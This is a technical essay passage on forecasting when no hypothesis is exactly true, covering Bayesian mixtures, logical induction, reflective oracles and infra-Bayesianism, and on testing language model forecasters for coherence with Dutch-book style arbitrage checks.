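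The same dependence appears in learning problems that don't involve probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. She can start with either conjecture and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. One colour must eventually stop appearing, so she will settle on the right answer, although she may never know that she has.

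If white and black swans alternate forever, both hypotheses are false. The ornithologist sticks with whichever conjecture she holds after the first swan, because neither colour ever again exceeds 70%. Adding "both colours keep appearing" to her list would not fix this, because no rule is certain to settle on the right one of these three hypotheses. Suppose white swans appear until the rule selects "all but finitely many are white", then black swans appear until it selects "all but finitely many are black", and so on. The rule has to switch each time, since otherwise it would be wrong if that colour continued forever. Both colours therefore keep appearing, but the rule never settles on the third hypothesis. The ornithologist could solve the original problem only because her background knowledge ruled out both colours appearing forever.

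### A hypothesis that is right about half the bits

When no hypothesis in a mixture is right about all of the data, the mixture may fail to learn even a part that one hypothesis predicts perfectly. Suppose that every bit is 0. One hypothesis gives 0 a probability of 1 on even bits and 1/2 on odd bits, and the other does the reverse. If they start with equal weights, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 3/4 on odd bits and 2/3 on even bits, and these forecasts never improve.

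Advocates of logical induction have used a worse case against mixtures, a sequence in which the even bits are always 1 and the odd bits look random. A plain hypothesis predicts the even bits perfectly and gives each odd bit a probability of one half. An informed hypothesis predicts every odd bit perfectly, but after every four odd bits it gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0.

| Probability given to the correct bits | Plain hypothesis | Informed hypothesis |
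|---|---|---|
| The four odd bits | 1/16 | 1 |
| The first three even bits | 1 | 1 |
| The eighth bit | 1 | 1/10 |
| The whole block of eight | 1/16 | 1/10 |

In each block, the informed hypothesis gains a factor of 16 on the plain one over the first seven bits and loses a factor of 10 on the eighth, so its relative weight grows by a factor of 1.6. If the weights start equal, the odds are 16 to 1 in its favour just before the first block's eighth bit, and the mixture gives that bit an 85% chance of being 0. After ten blocks, the odds are about 110 to 1. The mixture's forecast for the eighth bit of each block therefore gets worse, approaching a 90% chance of 0, although that bit has been 1 every time.

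The mixture does well by its own standard. The informed hypothesis loses about 2.30 per block and the plain one about 2.77, so a forecaster that must follow one of them throughout should follow the informed one. But a forecaster that could switch between them would do better by following each where it is reliable.

In a market, a trader can bet on the even bits alone. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the bit is 1 costs p dollars, and a trader buys 1 − p shares on every even bit. When p is 10 cents, it buys 0.9 shares for 9 cents and collects 90 cents, a gain of 81 cents per block. It never has more than 25 cents at risk if each bit is revealed before the next bet. A logical inductor's prices for the even bits must therefore tend to 1, however well another trader predicts the odd bits. The plain hypothesis lost its influence because it also had to assign probabilities to the odd bits.

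Experts that can abstain also solve the problem. A specialist that predicts 1 on every even bit and abstains on odd bits competes with the informed hypothesis only on even bits. The eighth bit of each block multiplies the specialist's weight relative to the informed hypothesis by 10. Starting from equal weights, the mixture gives the correct value of the eighth bit a probability of 0.55 in the first block, 0.92 in the second and 0.99 in the third. The informed hypothesis is the only active expert on odd bits, so the mixture predicts those perfectly.

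This works only if someone thinks to include the even-bit specialist. Logical induction doesn't require that, because its criterion covers every efficient trader, but the criterion doesn't limit how long the prices can take to become accurate. The specialist's regret bound of ln 2, by contrast, applies from the first bit.

Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that the mixture fails only because it gives the true sequence probability 0. Solomonoff's mixture is safer because if it contains a program with a mistake on every eighth bit, it also contains a corrected version. If the correction takes 20 extra bits, the corrected program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight but gains a factor of 10 on it with each block, so it overtakes the original after seven blocks. The reply is right about Solomonoff's mixture, but only because that mixture includes so many programs. A forecaster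 that can run only a few programs may not be able to include the corrected one.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Putnam argued that no program can do the equivalent of putting every possible pattern on the list, which would be the obvious remedy. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to detect every computable pattern eventually and make forecasts that a program could compute.

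The two conditions contradict each other for the same reason that no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture. Whatever program makes the forecasts, another program could always print a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. Take Laplace's rule, which after k ones in n bits gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Its first forecast is 1/2, so let the first bit be 1. The second forecast is 2/3, so let the second bit be 0. The third forecast is 1/2 again, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, even though the pattern is simple. Adding an expert that predicts alternating bits would fix this, but the enlarged forecaster would do just as badly on some other sequence.

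A mixture of all computable probability distributions would detect every computable pattern. But no program can list exactly those distributions, because no program can determine in general which programs always finish. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoided this problem by including programs that may stop producing output. A program can list all of these, and the mixture of the resulting distributions belongs to the same class, since a program can approximate its probabilities from below.

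Sterkenburg shows that this does not carry over to the mixture's forecasts, which are ratios of those probabilities. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. Another program could then use the approximations to print 1s until it had confirmed that the forecast for another 1 was above one half, print a 0, and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because the mixture eventually learns any computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. But the whole sequence would also be computable, and the mixture would be wrong at every 0, so it would never learn the sequence, which is a contradiction.

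A program can only approach the mixture's forecasts in the limit, so anyone who uses them must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that widening the class of rivals to everything computable in the limit does not help, because the same argument then applies to that wider class.

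The argument also shows that no forecaster can learn even all the patterns that require slightly more computation than it has available, because the sequence it fails to predict takes only a little longer to compute than the forecaster's own predictions.

Stuart Russell and his co-authors proposed another way to match a reasoner to its resources, which is to look for the program that performs best among all those a given machine can run. Such a program is called boundedly optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to design, whereas an auction produces a BRIA for any suitable list of hypotheses. But a BRIA may take a very long time to perform well, while a boundedly optimal program does so immediately. Oesterheld and colleagues also rule out a general theory of how best to spend a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours, on any given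 problem.

### Players that predict each other

Forecasters often face processes that contain other forecasters. In a repeated game, each player's best move depends on what the others will do, which depends in turn on what they expect that player to do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players can learn to predict one another's play if each gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. If the players also act optimally on their beliefs, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

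The condition is hard to meet because each player's list has to include the best response to the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which it is met. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is on the list, whatever probabilities the players start with.

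If the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, a player who thinks the opponent may be using it might do best to defect once and then return to cooperation. No strategy on the list does that, and adding one that does creates the need for further responses. Putting all computable strategies on the list doesn't help either, because a Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it considers.

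Leike and his co-authors solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about one another and about themselves. Each query specifies a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must return yes if the program prints 1 on that input with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, or if the program may never print anything, the oracle can return a random answer.

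This freedom defeats the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always print 0 after a yes and always print 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

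When players have access to a reflective oracle, their strategies include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. The program goes through a list of questions and builds a table of rounded answers, checking the answers so far against what programs do when run for a limited time. It abandons any table it finds to be inconsistent. As with Solomonoff's mixture, nobody can tell in general how accurate the current answers are.

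A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the players must also learn how the game works, because a Bayesian player may avoid a valuable action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous. Thompson sampling adds enough exploration by having the player draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. The 2016 paper proves that players who all do this converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two such players may defect against each other forever, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

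Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, concede that the earlier paper did not correctly state and prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and Taylor co-authored both papers. The new paper gives a proof for known repeated games and also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. The methods in both papers restore realizability for players that reason about each other, but they require far more computation than any real computer can perform.

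### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, weakens realizability instead of restoring it. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to everything, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real environment fits any of them. For example, "every even-numbered bit is 1" can be a complete hypothesis, represented by the set of all distributions that make those bits 1, whatever probabilities they give the odd-numbered ones.

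An agent with such a hypothesis chooses the action with the best worst case. It would buy a ticket that pays $1 if an even bit is 1 at any price below $1. It would not buy the same ticket on an odd bit for 30 cents, because some distribution in the set makes the ticket worthless. It would also refuse to sell that ticket for 70 cents, because another distribution makes it certain to pay out. If the agent learned that the chance of a 1 on odd bits always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it would buy below 40 cents and sell above 60 cents.

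In the long run, the agent should earn at least what the best policy would guarantee under any true hypothesis on its list. The list therefore only has to contain a true partial description of the environment, not the environment itself, which may be far too complex to describe. The drawback is that the agent can be too cautious. If odd bits are 1 in 90% of cases but no hypothesis on the list reflects that, the agent will keep refusing tickets at 30 cents that would gain 60 cents on average. Using a shorter description can also still take a lot of computation, since the worst case over a large set of distributions can be hard to find.

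### Learning that never settles

All these guarantees have a fixed target, such as the best expert or the true distribution. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) implies that many learners should not expect to reach such a target. It holds that the world is much bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to represent the best permanent solution. In that case, the agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution, which researchers call tracking.

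Suppose an event's probability alternates between 90% for 100 rounds and 10% for the next 100. A learner that can store only one permanent forecast should choose the long-run average, 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A learner that forecasts the average of the last ten outcomes has an error of about 0.12, even though it is badly wrong just after every change. A learner that can count to 100 could anticipate the changes and reduce the error to 0.09. So whether a learner should keep learning or settle on a fixed forecast depends on how large it is relative to its environment.

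This small world is a poor test for the hypothesis, because an agent gains nothing from having more capacity than it needs to count to 100. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) calls for artificial environments with two properties. More capacity should keep helping without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. The paper measures an agent by its average error over an endless future and splits this error into two parts, which resemble the errors caused by forgetting useful things and by losing the ability to learn new ones.

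Earlier experiments usually made the agent small by imposing an explicit limit, for example on how much information it can store. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) objects to such limits and instead places the agent inside an unbounded environment. This environment can simulate any agent of limited capacity as part of its own state, so it is always bigger than the agent it contains. It combines two of the four kinds of size, since it requires more computation than the agent has and also includes the agent.

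The hypothesis is a claim about which environments matter, so it doesn't contradict any theorem. But it reduces the value of guarantees that hold only in the limit. It also makes low regret relative to the best single expert less useful, because that expert may predict poorly. A forecaster can compete with changing sequences of experts, as some versions of the specialists method do, but the regret bound then grows with the number of changes.

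### Markets and belief webs

A critic of Bayesian epistemology made the 2026 proposal to treat a trader's wealth as a degree of truth, and argued that science faces this problem constantly. Bayesian methods start with a list of theories that contains the truth and narrow it down. Scientists usually don't have the true theory yet, and most of their work is constructing any theory that explains the data. Their theories are also partial. The conservation of energy, for example, doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers that a flaw. The critic prefers markets to a single probability distribution because traders can also be partial, and new ones can join the market later.

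The critic then proposed belief webs, in which each belief fits its neighbours but the whole web need not be consistent. Belief webs combine ideas from logical inductors and probabilistic dependency graphs. In both, a first layer holds probabilities for particular claims and a second layer connects them. For example, if the front half of a cat comes round a corner, the concept "cat" connects that observation to the prediction that the back half will follow. Belief webs would add further layers, because people build concepts out of other concepts.

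A belief web would also treat some actions as beliefs that make themselves true. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She thinks she has a 25% chance of training, so her overall chance of winning is 12%. Active inference, a theory of the brain, treats a goal as a belief held artificially high. If she fixes her probability of winning at 28%, she can make her beliefs consistent by raising her probability of training to 75%. But 75% is arbitrary, since a runner who wants to win should train. And if she fixed her probability of winning at 50%, she could make her beliefs consistent only by deceiving herself about what training achieves.

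The proposal replaces the fixed belief with a slight upward pressure on it. Evidence keeps the figures of 36% and 4% in place, but the probability of training depends on the runner herself, so it can rise almost to 1. This is an attractive account of how a reasoner could handle an environment that responds to its beliefs, but it has no precise definition or theorem yet. A web that makes only local repairs may also get stuck with a consistent but poor set of beliefs, such as one in which the runner is certain she won't train.

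One Bayesian reply is that any precise model can be written as a set of propositions, so models offer nothing that propositions lack. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who cannot list the models. A better reply is that a mixture's regret bound holds even if none of its models is true, so the mixture can simply cover the widest class of models that there is enough compute to run. The example of the odd and even bits shows that this defence works well only if the experts can abstain, and a mixture of abstaining experts already has much of what the critic values in a market.

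### Old evidence and new theories

Someone who adds a theory to a mixture can calculate the probability it would have given to all the past data and set its weight as if it had been there from the start. In a market, however, a new trader earns nothing from facts whose prices have already settled. Scientists do something in between. They count a theory's success with known facts, as Einstein did when general relativity explained Mercury's orbit, but they give it more credit for predicting something new, because a theorist can design a theory to fit facts that are already known.

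Solomonoff's mixture needs no such discount, because it gives longer programs less weight. Suppose the old data include 30 coin tosses. A program that treats them as random gives the results a probability of 1/2³⁰. A program that contains a list of the results predicts them perfectly, but it is about 30 bits longer, so its initial weight is smaller by the same factor and the two programs end up with about equal weight. If a program needs only 10 extra bits to reproduce all 30 results, it ends up with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the program that treats them as random. The extra weight is justified even though the results are old, because the shorter program captures a pattern in them.

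The critic answers that nobody can count the bits in a real scientific theory. Applying a theory to data takes many auxiliary assumptions, and a theorist can hide a lot of fitting in them. In one reply, Bayesians accept this and explain scientists' preference for new predictions as a safeguard. When people measure complexity badly, it makes sense to rely more on outcomes the theorist could not have known.

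Another reply is that simplicity matters only as a sign of how well a theory would predict data it was not fitted to. The statistician Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that, with enough data, a standard penalty for extra parameters is equivalent to leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. One could therefore test a theory directly by holding back some of the old data, though the test is fair only if the theorist hasn't already seen that part. Sterkenburg is also sceptical about simplicity. He points out that one can define the same class of Solomonoff mixtures without favouring short programs so directly, and that the mixtures learn because they give every hypothesis in the class some weight.

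Markets have no comparable way to credit a new theory for old facts. Rerunning the market with the new trader included from the start would change past prices, and therefore every other trader's orders. The other traders would also have to know that the new one had already seen the outcomes. Otherwise, they would lose money to it without learning anything about its theory. The critic acknowledged these difficulties and left open how a market could give partial credit.

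## Checking a set of forecasts before the answers are in

People who receive a list of forecasts often don't know what method produced them, and they may have to act before any of the questions settles. They can still test the list by treating the forecasts as prices. The test has four steps:

1. List the logical relations among the questions, such as which claims imply or exclude others.
2. Compute the largest profit that an opponent could lock in by betting at the forecast probabilities, whatever the answers turn out to be.
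3. Score the forecasts on any questions that have already settled.
4. Compare that score with the score of a simple baseline, such as answering one half every time.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. An opponent sells the forecaster one share of each for $1.20 in total. Exactly one share pays out $1, so the opponent keeps 20 cents. At least one forecast must be wrong, but the profit doesn't show which.

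### Conjunctions and conditionals

If A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.8, then "A and B" must have a probability of at least 0.5, because the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.3 + 0.2. Suppose the forecaster gives "A and B" only 0.4, and a bet on any claim pays $1 if the claim is true. The opponent sells one bet on A and one on B for a total of $1.50 and buys a bet on "A and B" for 40 cents, which leaves $1.10. If both claims are true, the opponent owes $2 and collects $1. Otherwise it owes at most $1. It therefore gains at least 10 cents in every case.

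A forecast for "B given A" is the price of a bet on B that is refunded to both sides if A is false. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to A, 0.8 to "B given A" and 0.3 to "A and B". The first two numbers imply that the third should be 0.4. The opponent buys one share of "A and B", sells one share of "B given A" and sells 0.8 of a share of A.

| Outcome | Gain on "A and B" | Gain on "B given A" | Gain on A | Total |
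|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are true | $0.70 | −$0.20 | −$0.40 | $0.10 |
| A is true, B is false | −$0.30 | $0.80 | −$0.40 | $0.10 |
| A is false | −$0.30 | $0 | $0.40 | $0.10 |

For a longer list, a computer can find the best combination of bets with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear limits. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the opponent to one share in total. In the first example, the opponent would trade half a share of each claim and gain 10 cents. This profit equals the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. Here, moving both forecasts to 0.5 changes each by 0.1, and no smaller change is enough to make them coherent.

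Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so the measure compares forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions. Testing for full coherence is NP-hard, so a complete check becomes infeasible for long lists of questions with complicated relations. In practice, people check small groups of questions instead.

### Adjusting the forecasts

If the prices never moved, the opponent could repeat the same bet forever. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a market in which trades move prices. A trader who moves a claim's price from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. In the first example, the opponent moves both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. It loses 18 cents on the true claim and gains 22 cents on the false one, a profit of 4 cents. The new prices are coherent,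 so the opponent can make no further profit.

The same method changes the three forecasts in the conditional example from 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 to about 0.457, 0.762 and 0.348. The third is now the product of the first two, and the opponent gains 1.1 cents. The measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 for a claim and its negation cost the forecaster 5.7 cents, while 0.5 and 0.6 cost only 1 cent, though both sums are off from 1 by 0.1.

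Another way to remove the profit is to replace the forecasts with the coherent set that has the smallest total squared difference from them. Dragonevskiy (2026) explains in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that this projection lowers the total squared error whatever the answers are. For the two forecasts of 0.6, the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

The guarantee doesn't cover each forecast separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%. If the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast, which was correct, worse. It improves the second by more, but that doesn't help someone who needed only the first.

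### Early tests on language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing AI systems this way when nobody can grade their individual answers (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023). They found that the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. For example, the models sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse from one year to the next, although a record can only improve.

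Paleka and his co-authors turned this idea into a larger experiment. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They combined the questions into related groups, such as A, B and "A and B", and applied ten checks. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of these forecasters received 5,000 groups, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

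Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. A pair fails if its probabilities are at least as inconsistent as 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation.

The researchers then compared each forecaster's guaranteed losses with its Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger losses also tended to be less accurate. The last column of the table shows whether a forecaster could pass by always answering one half.

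| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Does one half pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
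| The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

A forecaster that always answers one half passes seven of the ten checks. Its three failures include the two checks on conditional probabilities, which have the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. This makes sense, because a forecaster that gives every question the same probability fails these two checks unless that probability is 0 or 1.

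The correlations may arise partly because more capable models do better at most things. The error rate on a general college-level exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not far below those for the ten checks combined. Paleka and colleagues also excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, and they caution that their small selection may not represent future models.

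The researchers then used the adjusted prices as new forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question along with its negation or a paraphrase, removed the guaranteed profit and returned the adjusted answer. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more coherent on the check used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve accuracy or the results of other checks. The adjustment guarantees a better combined score for a claim and its negation, but the accuracy test covered only the original claim.

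### Tests on newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or some combination of them. Each of the 100 cases had 14 such questions, and the models answered each one in a separate session. The average profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's estimates, with one share in total at stake, ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

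In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the profit depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised it. So did some irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and the most harmful of these raised it about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced it almost to zero. When the same question was asked five times, 95% of the answers stayed the same, so the errors were mostly not random noise and averaging the five answers helped only a little.

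Yuan and her co-authors found a way to improve coherence and accuracy together. They tested it on forecasts by GPT-5.1, with web search, for 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones, and GPT-5.1 answered them all and gave its reasons. A smaller model trained on past outcomes then read the whole group and revised the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of order |
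|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

A set of forecasts violates order when it gives a claim a higher probability than something the claim implies. The two methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than the trained model, and one made the forecasts worse. Without the reasons, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about as much as projection did. Most of the trained model's gain in accuracy therefore depended on evidence that the probabilities did not contain.

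### Settled questions and baselines

Always answering one half gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so a higher score is a clear warning. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored above 0.25 when judging scientific evidence without further training. They told true claims from false ones better than chance, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

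A Brier score below 0.25 may still show little skill. In the stock experiment, the models scored from 0.197 to 0.216. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster that knew only this would score about 0.205 on the 14 questions. Real returns don't follow the curve exactly, but the comparison suggests a model could reach these scores without knowing anything about any particular stock.

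An average score can also hide what a forecaster does well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the outcome of every rare-event question perfectly but answers one half to the others gets a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.149 for a forecaster that knows only the two base rates. Perfect predictions on the rare-event questions improve the score by only 0.024. The paper recommends also reporting calibration and logarithmic loss.

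### Unproved mathematical claims

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They excluded eight that already had solutions when the model gave its estimates and five with faulty statements, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Always answering 10% would have scored about 0.09, but nobody could have known in advance to do that.

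The model's stated chances did help distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. In about 71% of pairs made up of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved problem had the higher stated chance. The experiment may overstate how overconfident the model is in general, because the model chose the problems itself and so was likely to pick ones whose chances it had overestimated.

These probabilities are about whether the model will succeed, not whether a conjecture is true. A model could give a probability near 1 that Goldbach's conjecture is true and a probability near 0 that the model can prove it. There appears to be no published test of how well calibrated current models are about the truth of unproved conjectures. One could record their forecasts and wait for mathematicians to settle the conjectures, but the ones settled first may be unusually easy, so the results might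 not apply to the rest.

A set of forecasts can be checked for coherence before the answers are known. For example, if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, then infinitely many differ by at most 6. Nobody has proved either claim, but a forecaster that gives 0.95 to the first and 0.90 to the second is incoherent. Suppose the forecaster uses these probabilities as prices for contracts that pay $1 if the claim is true. An opponent can sell it the first contract and buy the second, and will make at least 5 cents whether or not the claims are true.

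### What a pass shows

If a forecaster passes, a single probability distribution could produce its answers, at least within the groups tested. That distribution may be absurd, since, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Training a model only to avoid guaranteed losses can produce such forecasts. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model on factual questions while penalising it for the profit an opponent could make. In two of four runs, its answers became more coherent but it did no better than chance at chains of reasoning. When it failed, the model either gave every claim a probability of one half or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for squared error on known facts prevented most such failures, and eight of ten runs met the stability standard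 he had set in advance. These results come from one researcher's preprint on small models, but they are consistent with the theory.

Forecasts that pass a set of checks may also still be vulnerable to bets that no one thought to try. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for chains of implication. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, looked for other errors and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration did not fix this. Dragonevskiy found that a model with seven billion parameters was nearly coherent when all the questions had the same format, but an opponent could gain an average of 6 cents per share by betting on differences between its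 answers in Russian and in English.

Searching for failures is a stronger test than sampling questions at random. Fluri and his co-authors showed this with the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who should win, but it sometimes greatly changed the program's evaluation. A search that repeatedly modified the worst positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The search still covered only the kinds of error the researchers had defined.

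No language model in these experiments is known to satisfy the logical induction criterion or an approximation to it. The experiments test whether an opponent can lock in a profit from a finite list of questions, and no finite record can show whether a system meets the criterion. The criterion also provides no measure of how close a system comes to meeting it.
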